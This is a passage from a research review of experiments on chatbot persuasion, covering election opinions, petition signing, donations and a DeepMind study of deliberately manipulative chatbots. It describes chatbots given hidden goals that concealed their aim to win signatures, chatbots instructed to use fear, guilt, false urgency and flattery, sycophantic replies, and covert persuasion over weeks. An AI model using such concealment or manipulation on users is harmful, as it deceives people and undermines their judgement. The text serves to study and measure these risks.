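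The team gave some chatbots the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also age, gender, party and other details. This increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found no significant loss of persuasion when they removed personalisation, although the comparison was too small to rule out a moderate loss. People may respond to political evidence in fairly similar ways, which would leave little for tailoring to exploit, and a campaign can ask a chatbot to produce facts without knowing anything about the voter.

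### Results from other experiments

Other studies provide less consistent evidence than the two December studies that chatbots are powerful persuaders. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring a message nor making it interactive clearly improved on a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues, with a far larger sample, did find a benefit from conversation. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model added another 2.9, so most of the effect came from what static text, such as a leaflet, could also provide.

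Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared AI persuaders with human ones. The two were about equally persuasive on average, with a pooled Hedges' *g* of 0.02 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. Because the comparison was with people who were also trying to persuade, the result does not mean that the AI persuaders had no effect.

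The tie is an average of conflicting results. About 76% of the variation between estimates reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues found that the AI model, subject and format together explained most of the differences, and that AI did relatively better in conversations than in single messages. But they had only 12 estimates, and they warn that an analysis with so many factors may be fitting noise. Their search ended in May 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that AI was clearly more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

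The meta-analysis also shows that researchers have seldom measured what people do. Ten of its 12 estimates concern attitudes or ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, and one concerns intentions. The only estimate of behaviour concerns whether people followed the persuader's advice in a quiz.

### When nobody tells the chatbot to persuade

In nearly all these experiments, researchers told the chatbot to change the participant's mind, so the results may not apply to people who ask a chatbot about a headache or a tax form.

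Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in 6,000 simulated everyday conversations about marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations. Language models wrote both sides, and only some of the chatbots were told to persuade. All but three of the 7,657 chatbot replies they examined contained at least one of 40 listed techniques. Appeals to logic were the most common, appearing in 69% of replies. Of popular human answers to similar questions on Reddit, 63% contained at least one technique.

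The figure is near 100% mainly because the list is so broad. It includes encouragement and logical argument, so a chatbot that gave a reason for its advice would count as persuading. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot tells a depressed student that more than 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode, which counts as "social proof". The audit covers how chatbots talk, but no people took part in the conversations, so it cannot show whether anyone's beliefs change as a result.

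In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 British adults to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Three groups then had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough with one group and that it had gone too far with another, and gave it no position with the third. They never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views aloud, so that the researchers could separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of thinking about the topic.

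Compared with the control group, people who talked to the "not far enough" model moved 0.96 points towards that view, and people who talked to the "too far" model moved 0.38 points the other way. The model with no assigned position also moved opinion by 0.37 points towards "not far enough", equivalent to nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The likely reason is a lean in the model itself, though the study covers only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Some participants may also have merely become more willing to voice a socially approved view.

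Sycophancy does not explain this pattern well. A chatbot that only flattered people would push feminists one way and their critics the other, but this one moved the average opinion in one direction. Frantzi and colleagues judged 98% of the conversations with no assigned position to be sycophantic. Across all the conversations, opinions changed no more in the sycophantic ones than in the few others. People did feel that a sycophantic model agreed with them more, and rated it more persuasive.

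This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers did not randomise sycophancy, and nearly every conversation contained it, which left few for comparison. Their estimate of its effect was close to zero, but the margin of error was about half a point either way, which is larger than the effect of the chatbot with no position. The conversations were also about feminism, so the result may not hold when users discuss their own plans, as Marek did.

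### From a rating to a vote

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part in research, and the British participants were crowd-workers who received a fixed fee. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they continued for seven on average, so boredom was not much of an obstacle. However, they had set aside the time and weren't hearing from a rival campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues consider it unclear whether people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political conversations with a chatbot in ordinary life.

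The outcomes are also self-reports. After nine minutes of argument, participants may change their answers out of politeness or because they have guessed the study's purpose. Persistence is some evidence against this, since politeness should wear off. When the British team contacted participants a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained. Vargiu and Nai put the figure for the US election experiment at about a third. At these rates, a ten-point shift would shrink to three or four points within a month, unless further conversations renewed it. The conspiracy study found no decay. People may retain a specific factual correction better than a new opinion on a contested policy, but nobody has tested that explanation across these studies.

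Participants' beliefs about the chatbot may also affect how much it persuades them. Lin and colleagues told their US participants that the AI was neutral and that the study was about how humans and AI interact, and revealed the AI's instructions only afterwards. Few campaigns could honestly describe their chatbots as neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model is less persuasive to people who see it as politically biased. A campaign that hid its chatbot's purpose to avoid this effect would be deceiving voters about the source, even if every claim the chatbot made was true.

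A shift of a few points would not change most people's votes. A voter who moves from 10 to 13 on a scale where 100 means strong support for Trump still prefers Harris. Only people near the middle could switch candidates after a shift that small.

Lin and colleagues asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 pp among those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 pp among those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. The team had not planned this analysis in advance. In Canada, the share choosing Carney's party was 8.4 pp higher among people who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot than among those who talked to the pro-Poilievre one, and the corresponding gap for Poilievre's party was 9.8 pp. The Polish gaps were 9.5 and 6.3 pp. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai put a realistic estimate of political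 advertising's effect on vote choices at less than one percentage point. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, describes the chatbots in both studies as effectively but "not extraordinarily" persuasive.

Participants also rated how likely they were to vote. American supporters of each candidate put their chances about two points higher after hearing from their own side's chatbot than after hearing from the other side's. There was no reliable difference of this kind in the Canadian experiment. Canadians who had initially put their chances below 100% raised them by more than five points after chatting with their own side's chatbot, but such a rise can occur without persuasion, because people who give an unusually low answer once tend to give a more typical one the next time.

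The effect across a whole electorate would be still smaller, because only some voters would talk to a chatbot and the effects fade. If 5% of voters talked to one like the pro-Harris chatbot, and it raised the candidate's support among them by 2.1 percentage points, the candidate would gain about one extra vote per 1,000 voters. If the effect on votes faded as fast as the effect on opinions, the gain a month later would be about one vote per 3,000 voters. Few elections have been closer than that.

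These results all concern intentions. Ballots are secret, so researchers cannot check how any participant voted, though they can check records of signed petitions and donations.

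## The petition and donation experiments: opinion and action move separately

People's actions often don't match their opinions, and psychologists have studied why since the 1930s. In one of the earliest studies, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled the United States with a young Chinese couple, when prejudice against Asian people was common and open. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and other establishments, and only one refused to serve them. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to ask the same places whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race as guests". Of the 128 that answered, 118 said no.

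LaPiere's 1934 study became a standard example of people failing to act on their attitudes, but it is weak evidence for that. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, repeat an old objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, think psychologists have commonly misread LaPiere. On their account, he saw an attitude as a tendency to act and was warning that a questionnaire may fail to measure it. Either way, the letters alone would have been a poor predictor of how the couple were treated.

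By the late 1960s at least 45 studies had compared what people said with what they did. In one from 1937, students' attitudes to cheating had almost no relation to whether they cheated when they marked their own tests. The psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed this work in 1969 and found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour are "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, so at .30 attitudes account for 9% of the differences in what people do.

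Wicker suggested that psychologists might do without the idea of attitudes. Later meta-analyses found more support for it, with average correlations between attitudes and behaviour of about 0.36 to 0.51. Ajzen and colleagues attributed much of the earlier failure to predict behaviour to mismatched questions. Researchers had asked about general attitudes, such as concern for the environment, and used the answers to predict a single act, such as taking part in a recycling scheme. People's attitude to the act itself predicts it much better.

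These correlations don't show what happens when somebody changes a person's attitude. Festinger (1964), in *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, searched for studies that had tested this and found only three. In one, researchers gave a randomly chosen half of a group of mothers a pamphlet that argued for starting toilet training at 24 months. Right after reading it, the mothers raised their preferred starting age by 2.3 months on average, and most of that change remained six months later. Yet they began training 1.2 months later than they had first thought right, while the mothers who had not read the pamphlet began 2.0 months later. Festinger guessed that events in an ordinary household delay toilet training whatever the parents believe. Only 34 mothers in each group had started training, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but it found no sign that the lasting change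 of opinion had changed the mothers' behaviour.

Better evidence came four decades later, though for intentions rather than opinions. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned a treatment, significantly strengthened people's intention to do something, and then recorded what they did. The treatments raised intentions by a Cohen's *d* of 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36. Cohen's *d* is Hedges' *g* without the correction for sample size. If people's answers on a seven-point intention scale typically differ from the average by 1.5 points, a *d* of 0.66 is a rise of one point. If their weekly exercise typically differs from the average by an hour, a *d* of 0.36 is about 22 extra minutes.

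Part of that gap may come from how the experiments were chosen. Chance affects every estimate, so including only experiments with a significant rise in intention favours those in which chance pushed the intention estimate up. This selection does not inflate the estimates for behaviour.

Intentions also explain only some of the change in behaviour. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, report that Webb and Sheeran found 15 further experiments in which the treatment hardly changed intentions (0.07) but behaviour still rose by 0.20. Something else in the treatments must have changed behaviour, such as greater confidence or practical help. Still, experiments that changed intentions more tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57.

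### What stops people from acting

A chatbot might convince an office worker who takes the bus that cycling to work would be good for her heart. She might tell it that she will start on Monday, and then take the bus every day that week. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, call people like her "inclined abstainers" and conclude that they account for most of the mismatch between intentions and behaviour. Much less of it comes from people who act without having intended to.

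The most obvious reason is that acting takes money and time. Rosa would need a bicycle, a lock, and another 20 minutes each morning. People are more likely to carry out an intention when the act is easy, which depends on money, time, skills and other people's cooperation. Conner and Norman suggest this may be why intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in more deprived circumstances.

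She also needs an opportunity, which often depends on earlier steps. If she doesn't pump up the tyres on Sunday, she won't have the option on Monday.

People may also forget to do what they intended. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of healthy young adults forgot an intended action after a five-second delay. When the researchers divided the participants' attention, 24% forgot.

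Habit also makes change harder for Rosa. She has walked to the same bus stop for six years, and when people do something often in a stable setting, the setting can trigger the behaviour before they think about what they intend to do. One-off acts don't have this problem. Conner and Norman report that changing people's attitudes had larger effects on occasional acts, such as attending a cancer screening, than on frequent ones, such as what they eat.

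Finally, Rosa's new attitude may not be strong enough to last. If a colleague tells her on Monday about a crash, she may decide that the bus is fine. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions wavered. When a stranger's arguments change someone's opinion in nine minutes, and about a third of the change remains a month later, the new opinion is unlikely to be stable.

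Psychologists have a simple remedy for some of these problems, called an implementation intention. Instead of resolving to cycle more, Rosa decides that if it is 7.30 and she has finished her coffee, she will take the bicycle out of the hall. Tying the act to a cue she is bound to meet gives her less to remember and fewer chances to put it off, though it doesn't remove obstacles such as the price of a bicycle.

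### Real petitions and real money

A researcher could therefore have expected chatbots that move opinions by several points to move behaviour less, or not measurably. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, which reports two experiments run in September 2025 and March 2026. They recruited 14,779 UK adults and collected 17,950 sets of results, because some people took part in both experiments. Several of the researchers had also worked on the British opinion experiments published in December 2025.

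Participants first rated their support for a petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. The petitions were real and included the Electoral Reform Society's call for seats in parliament to match votes, a Compassion in World Farming petition on the suffering of mother pigs, and Refugee Action's campaign to let asylum seekers work. The researchers randomly assigned about four in five participants to a chatbot instructed to persuade them to sign, without revealing that this was its purpose. The rest talked to a chatbot about a neutral subject, such as fluoride or artificial sweeteners. The conversations averaged about seven minutes.

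Everyone could then sign by opening a separate page, entering their first name, surname and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the organisation, and pressing a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step, and the signatures went to the actual petitions.

The persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points compared with the neutral one in the first experiment, and by 19.7 points in the second. That is about one extra signature for every eight persuasive conversations in the first experiment and one for every five in the second.

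The researchers also measured what participants did with money.

| Behaviour | First experiment (8,000 people) | Second experiment (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Giving from their own study bonus to the organisation | +4.9 pp of the bonus, or £0.08 | No such test |
| Clicking a screen to raise money for the organisation, at £0.03 a click | +2.3 clicks, or about £0.07 | No such test |
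| Directing charity money to the organisation rather than elsewhere | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |

The effects did not simply shrink as participants had to give up more. Participants gave up nothing by directing charity money, because they could never have kept it, but the conversations changed those choices less than they changed petition signing, which required a minute and an email address. Donations from participants' own bonuses, which were between £0.50 and £4, rose by pennies. The clicking result is the least secure, because it was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty.

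The second experiment used some newer models, but it also replaced two of the eight petitions and added instructions designed to produce action, so the rise in signing from 12.8 to 19.7 points doesn't show that chatbots became more persuasive in six months. One instruction, to supply facts about the issue, appeared in both experiments. It raised signing by about 12 points in September and 16 in March, so the new instructions don't account for all of the increase.

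In the second experiment behaviour moved more than attitudes, the reverse of the usual gap. Support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, which is at least 0.39 standard deviations, because a yes-or-no outcome cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. Participants faced few of Rosa's obstacles because they could sign directly after the conversation, before they had time to forget, change their minds or fall back into a routine. The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when the form is already on the screen. Far fewer people might have signed if they had needed to find the petition themselves the next day.

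Some people may have signed the petition out of politeness. That matters less here than it does for a rating of agreement, because the signature still counts and the organisation can still email the signer.

The neutral chat also limits what the figures show, because participants who had discussed sweeteners for seven minutes then saw the petition without first hearing about the cause or being asked to sign. The difference between the groups therefore includes the effects of that information and request, as well as any skill in the chatbot's arguments. A group that read a one-page leaflet with the same request would have shown how much the conversation added. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages in earlier experiments on petition signing, but those experiments varied widely in their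 methods and petitions.

### Different instructions for opinions and signatures

More surprisingly, the chatbot versions that most increased support for the petition did not reliably gain more signatures. We would expect them to if the chatbots won signatures by persuading people to support the cause. In the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of instruction to make 15 persuasive versions, the correlation between a version's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05. In the second experiment, across eight sets of instructions, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

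The main example of this separation is the use of facts. The British opinion experiments had found that chatbots changed opinions most when they filled their replies with factual claims, and factual claims also worked well for raising support here. In the first experiment, the instruction to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a set of randomly chosen persuasive instructions. But the two had about the same effect on signing, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the factual instruction was again among the best at raising support but came last of the eight on signing.

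The other instructions drew on psychological research about action. For the petition on mother pigs, one chatbot might describe a caged sow in enough detail to make the person angry. Another might ask exactly when and where the person will sign (an implementation intention). A third might remark that the person seems like someone who acts on their values. Others might get the person to agree to small statements before asking for the signature, ask them to imagine regretting tomorrow that they did nothing, or explain what earlier signatures achieved. The last set of instructions described all these approaches, along with the factual one, and let the model choose.

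All eight instructions raised petition signing. The combined instructions raised it most, by 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 and escalating commitments at 20.6. Facts about the issue raised it least, by 16.2 points. The 7.5-point gap between the largest and smallest effects was less than half the smallest effect. Effects on support varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some instructions that clearly increased signing had no detectable effect on support.

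Implementation intentions probably gained so little over the rest because participants would have the form in front of them within a minute or so. A plan for when and where to act helps people remember to act and recognise an opportunity, and these participants needed little help with either.

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the split between opinions and signatures by distinguishing persuasion from mobilisation, as political campaigns do. Persuasion changes the minds of people who disagree or don't care, as when a party's volunteers argue with undecided voters. Mobilisation gets people who already agree to act, as when a party drives its own supporters to the polling station. They found that the chatbots changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition, and changed signing mostly among people who had. Supporters had less room to raise their ratings, but a check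 suggested that this did not account for the pattern.

The people whose minds changed were mostly not the people whose behaviour changed, and in this situation a belief score is a poor surrogate for action. Someone who tested these chatbots only on opinions would have picked the factual version as the most powerful and overlooked most of the people the conversations moved to act. But the analysis by prior support was exploratory, meaning the team had not committed to it before seeing the data, so it needs repeating.

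### How far the correlations can be trusted

The correlation of 0.05 is weak evidence that support and signing are unrelated, because it rests on only 15 points on a graph. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. For the second experiment, with eight points, the interval runs from about −0.60 to 0.79. Webb and Sheeran's figure of 0.57 for the relation between changes in intention and changes in behaviour lies just outside the first interval and well inside the second.

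Random error would also pull these correlations towards zero. Each version in the first experiment had only about 430 participants, so chance could shift its signing rate by roughly two percentage points. If the versions' true effects on signing differed by only a few points, chance could hide much of any real correlation.

Even a perfectly measured correlation of zero across chatbot versions would not show that attitude and action are unrelated within a person. For example, two chatbots might each talk to 100 people, half of whom already support a petition. The factual chatbot convinces ten doubters, six of whom sign as a result, and prompts eight supporters to sign. The planning chatbot convinces two doubters, one of whom signs as a result, and prompts 13 supporters to sign. Each chatbot gains 14 signatures, although the factual one changes five times as many minds. Seven people sign because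 a chatbot changed their minds, but comparing the two totals would suggest that changing minds makes no difference to signing.

The results for the factual instruction are harder to dismiss because they come from direct comparisons between randomly assigned groups. In the first experiment, it raised support much more than the alternatives did but gained no more signatures. In the second, where the team had planned this comparison in advance, it trailed the other instructions by about four points on signing. The experiments were six months apart and had only some models in common, but in both, the instruction's advantage on attitudes did not carry over to signing.

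Self-reported learning shows a similar pattern. In the first experiment, the versions that participants said taught them more also raised support more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between learning and signing was −0.15. Here 15 data points are enough to tell the two correlations apart, since their 95% intervals, roughly 0.65 to 0.96 and −0.61 to 0.39, don't overlap. But participants rated both learning and support in the same questionnaire. Someone who wanted to be agreeable could have rated both higher, so the higher correlation may partly reflect that tendency.

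The factual chatbots still raised signing by 16.2 points over a neutral chat, about four fifths of the average effect of the other instructions. All eight groups talked to a chatbot instructed to get them to sign, and this mattered much more than which technique it used.

Ajzen and colleagues' principle of matched questions suggests another reading. Support for a petition is a fairly general attitude. The attitude closest to signing would be something like "it is worth giving this charity my name and email address now", and a chatbot could strengthen that without making anyone care more about pigs. The chatbots may therefore have changed minds about signing rather than about the cause. The correlations cannot rule this out, because they compare signing with support for the petition. They are still a good reason not to use opinion ratings to predict which chatbot will change behaviour, or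 by how much.

### Other tests with donations

Attitudes can also change without a matching change in donations. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality in conversations about giving to charity. The changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how much empathy they felt, but had no consistent effect on how much they gave. Trust alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of how well the chatbot raised money.

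*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* makes a more direct comparison, between AI and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. In about a thousand text conversations, 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to give real money to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective. Both sides were asking for the same thing, so the difference cannot come merely from hearing about the cause, which was an objection to the petition experiments. It is less clear that AI would beat canvassers at their usual work, because here they had to type, which is slow, and couldn't talk to people face to face. In the same project's opinion experiments, elite debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters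 who had received extra coaching.

Some conversations with chatbots don't even change the views people express. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *From Synthetic to Human*, tried to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour with personalised chatbots, standard chatbots and plain written statements. The views of 1,200 real people barely shifted, while those of participants simulated by language models shifted significantly. A campaign that tested its chatbot on simulated people would therefore have greatly overestimated its effect.

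### Getting people to talk

Participants in the petition experiments earned about £12 an hour, so each seven-minute conversation cost roughly £1.40 in pay. It took five to eight conversations to gain one extra signature, so each extra signature cost between £7 and £11, excluding pay for the rest of the questionnaire. A campaign would not normally pay people to chat, but it would still have to get their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues think getting attention may be the main limit on changing behaviour with AI, more than the choice of technique.

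*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez and Nikolovski, November 2026) supports them on this. Velez and Nikolovski randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One was built to argue covertly against the user's view on an economic policy, but only when the subject arose naturally. It had little effect on users' views. They point out that the usual experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation has begun, not how often such conversations happen. Their experiment measured views rather than actions, but if a cause seldom comes up in conversation, a chatbot will also have few chances to ask users to sign a petition for it.

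This problem may affect mobilisation less than persuasion. People who already care about a cause are more likely to bring it up or agree to talk about it, and they are also the people the chatbots moved to sign petitions.

### Influence on small, lawful acts

The petition experiments show that chatbots can change what people do, not only what they think or say. Across the two experiments, the persuasive conversations produced more than 2,000 signatures that neutral ones would not have. Participants were assigned to conversations at random, so confounding and reverse causation cannot explain the difference.

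The experiments do not establish distortion. Signing a petition one already agrees with is an ordinary political act, and a chatbot's reminder can make it more likely without damaging anyone's judgement. The chatbots were told not to reveal that they were seeking a signature, and this concealment was the closest the experiments came to a distorting technique. A few of the approaches, such as flattering labels and a series of escalating small commitments, also rely more on psychological pressure than on reasons. It is arguable whether these techniques count as manipulative or deceptive under the EU's ban. An authority would also need evidence that they substantially reduced people's ability to make an informed decision, and the experiments did not test what participants understood about the petition, the organisation or the emails they had agreed to receive. The factual chatbots, which relied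 least on psychological pressure, still achieved most of the effect.

The experiments did not find harm either. Participants gave up a few minutes and a few pence, and received some extra email. Whether the petitions were good for anyone else is a political question. All of them came from charities and campaign groups, and none called for lower taxes or tighter immigration rules, so the experiments do not show whether a chatbot would do as well for causes like these.

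The experiments provide the least evidence about major decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the acts they tested as relatively undemanding and leave open whether the effects extend to something like vaccination. Signing a petition took a minute, so a participant could do it on impulse. To resign and mortgage his house, Marek had to hold to his intention for several weeks, write to his employer and meet with a bank, and he could have reconsidered at every step. But his chatbot also had more time to influence him, because it was there every night, while each chatbot in the experiments had only seven minutes.

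## The manipulation experiments on policy, investment and health choices

The petition experiments left open whether chatbots change behaviour by impairing people's judgement. Researchers at Google DeepMind came closer to that question by instructing a chatbot to manipulate people. Their paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement, then made choices that they believed would cost them money.

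### Manipulation as a process and as an outcome

Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion is open about its goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves people free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

One of the study's invented sleeping tablets works within 20 minutes for 90% of users but leaves 30% of them groggy the next morning. A chatbot would be persuading rationally if it openly recommended the tablet and gave both figures. It would be manipulating a tired parent if it warned that one more bad night could cause a crash that killed the children on the school run, even if the tablet was the better choice.

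On this view, manipulation always does process harm, because it tries to undermine someone's reasoning. It does outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them. If the parent ignores the warning, there is process harm but no outcome harm. For ethical reasons, the experiments did not try to cause the significant harm required for the EU's ban to apply.

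The team measured a stand-in for each kind of harm. For process harm, this was propensity, the share of the chatbot's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues. Six are appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, pressure to conform, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, and "othering and maligning", which means disparaging or unfairly blaming another group. The other two are sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user, and sowing doubt about the user's own perception or memory. Invented statistics are not on the list, so the false job figure that Ilse's training school gave her might not have counted.

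To assess outcome harm, Akbulut and colleagues measured how much more often people changed their beliefs or took an action after talking to the chatbot than after reading printed arguments. They call this "persuasive" efficacy because it includes people whom the chatbot persuaded with good reasons. It also includes changes that did people no harm.

### Three conditions and three kinds of choice

The experiments randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. In the first, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative cues to achieve it. In the second, it had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. People in these two groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the chatbot. The third group had no chatbot and instead turned over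 on-screen cards that also favoured one side.

| Domain | Belief, on a scale from 0 to 100 | In-principle commitment | Monetary commitment (UK amounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy | Signing an anonymous petition | Giving up some of a £3 bonus to a non-profit |
| Finance | How to split a hypothetical £1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one | Asking to discuss the plan with a professional adviser | Investing an extra £1 bonus in the chosen plan |
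| Health | Preference between two supplements | Asking to consult a health adviser | Giving up some of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The researchers measured belief change in two ways, depending on where people started. Those who began neutral or on the chatbot's side counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Those who began on the other side counted as having switched if they crossed the midpoint, so moving from 49 to 51 counted but moving from 10 to 45 did not.

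### Results in each domain

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. In the finance experiments, 99 people in the card group strengthened their belief and 489 did not, so the odds were 99/489, or about 0.20. In the group whose chatbot was instructed to manipulate, 316 did and 328 did not, so the odds were about 0.96. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 4.76. As percentages, 17% of the card group and 49% of the chatbot group strengthened their belief, so the chatbot group was about three times as likely to do so, not nearly five times.

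The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. Brackets contain the odds ratio relative to the cards. An asterisk marks a difference from the cards that is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** strengthened belief | 47% | 55% (1.39)* | 56% (1.46)* |
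| Switched sides | 31% | 46% (1.83)* | 49% (2.10)* |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% (1.25)* | 40% (1.34)* |
| Donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| **Finance:** strengthened belief | 17% | 42% (3.53)* | 49% (4.76)* |
| Switched funds | 35% | 62% (3.05)* | 65% (3.44)* |
| Asked for advice | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38)* | 62% (1.52)* |
| **Health:** strengthened belief | 58% | 50% (0.73)* | 59% (1.04) |
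| Switched supplements | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42)* |
| Asked for advice | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The largest effects were in finance. Both versions of the chatbot moved beliefs much more than the cards did, and both led more people to invest their bonus. This probably did not harm them, even under the rules of the game. In the British and American versions, a good result would add a full pound or dollar to the bonus and a bad one would take away half, so investing paid on average unless a bad result was more than twice as likely as a good one. The bonus also went into whatever mix of funds the participant had already chosen, so investing it did not mean siding with the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details. If so, some of them invested because they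 understood the choice better, not because the chatbot distorted their judgement.

Asking for advice is also an odd measure of manipulation, because someone who wants a professional to look over an investment plan or a supplement is usually being careful.

In the policy experiments, beliefs and petition signing both rose, but the design helped link them. Participants saw a petition that matched their own final opinion, and the study measured whether they signed one that matched the chatbot's goal. Moving someone across the midpoint of the opinion scale therefore changed which petition they saw. The published counts suggest that this explains most of the increase in signing. Assuming nobody who began on the chatbot's favoured side left it, the share of people ending on that side who signed was about 49% after reading the cards, 50% after talking to the chatbot with only a hidden goal, and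 52% after talking to the one told to manipulate. In the British petition experiments, people's opinions did not determine which petition they saw, which may be one reason support and signing moved separately.

Donations to the non-profits did not rise significantly, but their estimated odds ratio was 1.25, the same as for petition signing after using the hidden-goal chatbot. The donation estimate is less precise because fewer people donated than signed, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.98 to 1.58. The experiments did not establish an effect on donations, but they are only weak evidence against one.

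In the health experiments, the chatbot told to manipulate got more people to switch their preferred supplement than the cards did, while the chatbot given only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Neither chatbot significantly changed what people did. Participants found the chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than in the other domains, and Akbulut and colleagues think safety training on health topics may have made it stilted.

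### What the one-sided cards can show

The cards provide the leaflet comparison that the British petition experiments lacked. For a policy, participants had to read all six cards arguing for or against it. For a fund, they saw three reasons to buy it and three reasons to avoid the other one. The odds ratios therefore measure what a chatbot adds to one-sided printed arguments, and its effect compared with no persuasion could be larger.

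This baseline also affects the ranking of the domains. King (2026) reported in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, that the AI was least effective on health. Yet 55% of the people who could switch sides did so after talking to the manipulative chatbot about supplements, compared with 49% after talking to it about policy. Its effect on health looks small partly because the health cards were so persuasive. They were written as customer reviews ("Out cold in 15 minutes!"), while the policy cards imitated summaries of search results. Nobody knows how the domains would have ranked if the cards had been equally persuasive in each.

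The cards and the chatbot also differ in length, interactivity and amount of information, so a difference in their effects cannot show that manipulation was responsible. Testing that requires comparing the manipulative chatbot with one that argues for the same side without manipulating.

### More manipulation, similar behaviour

The two chatbot groups nearly provide that comparison. Another AI model checked every reply in the policy experiments for the eight cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering and maligning.

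The chatbot told to manipulate used manipulative cues in more than three times as many replies as the other version, but the outcomes were nearly the same. It did significantly better on only three of the 12 measures, all of them beliefs about funds or supplements. It produced slightly more action on each of the six behaviours, by between 0.1 and 2.4 percentage points, but none of these differences was statistically significant. A small added effect remains possible. For petition signing, the data are compatible with anything from about two percentage points fewer signatures to about five more.

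Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller experiment with a similar result. The experiment measured the beliefs of 610 people in the UK and their willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour.

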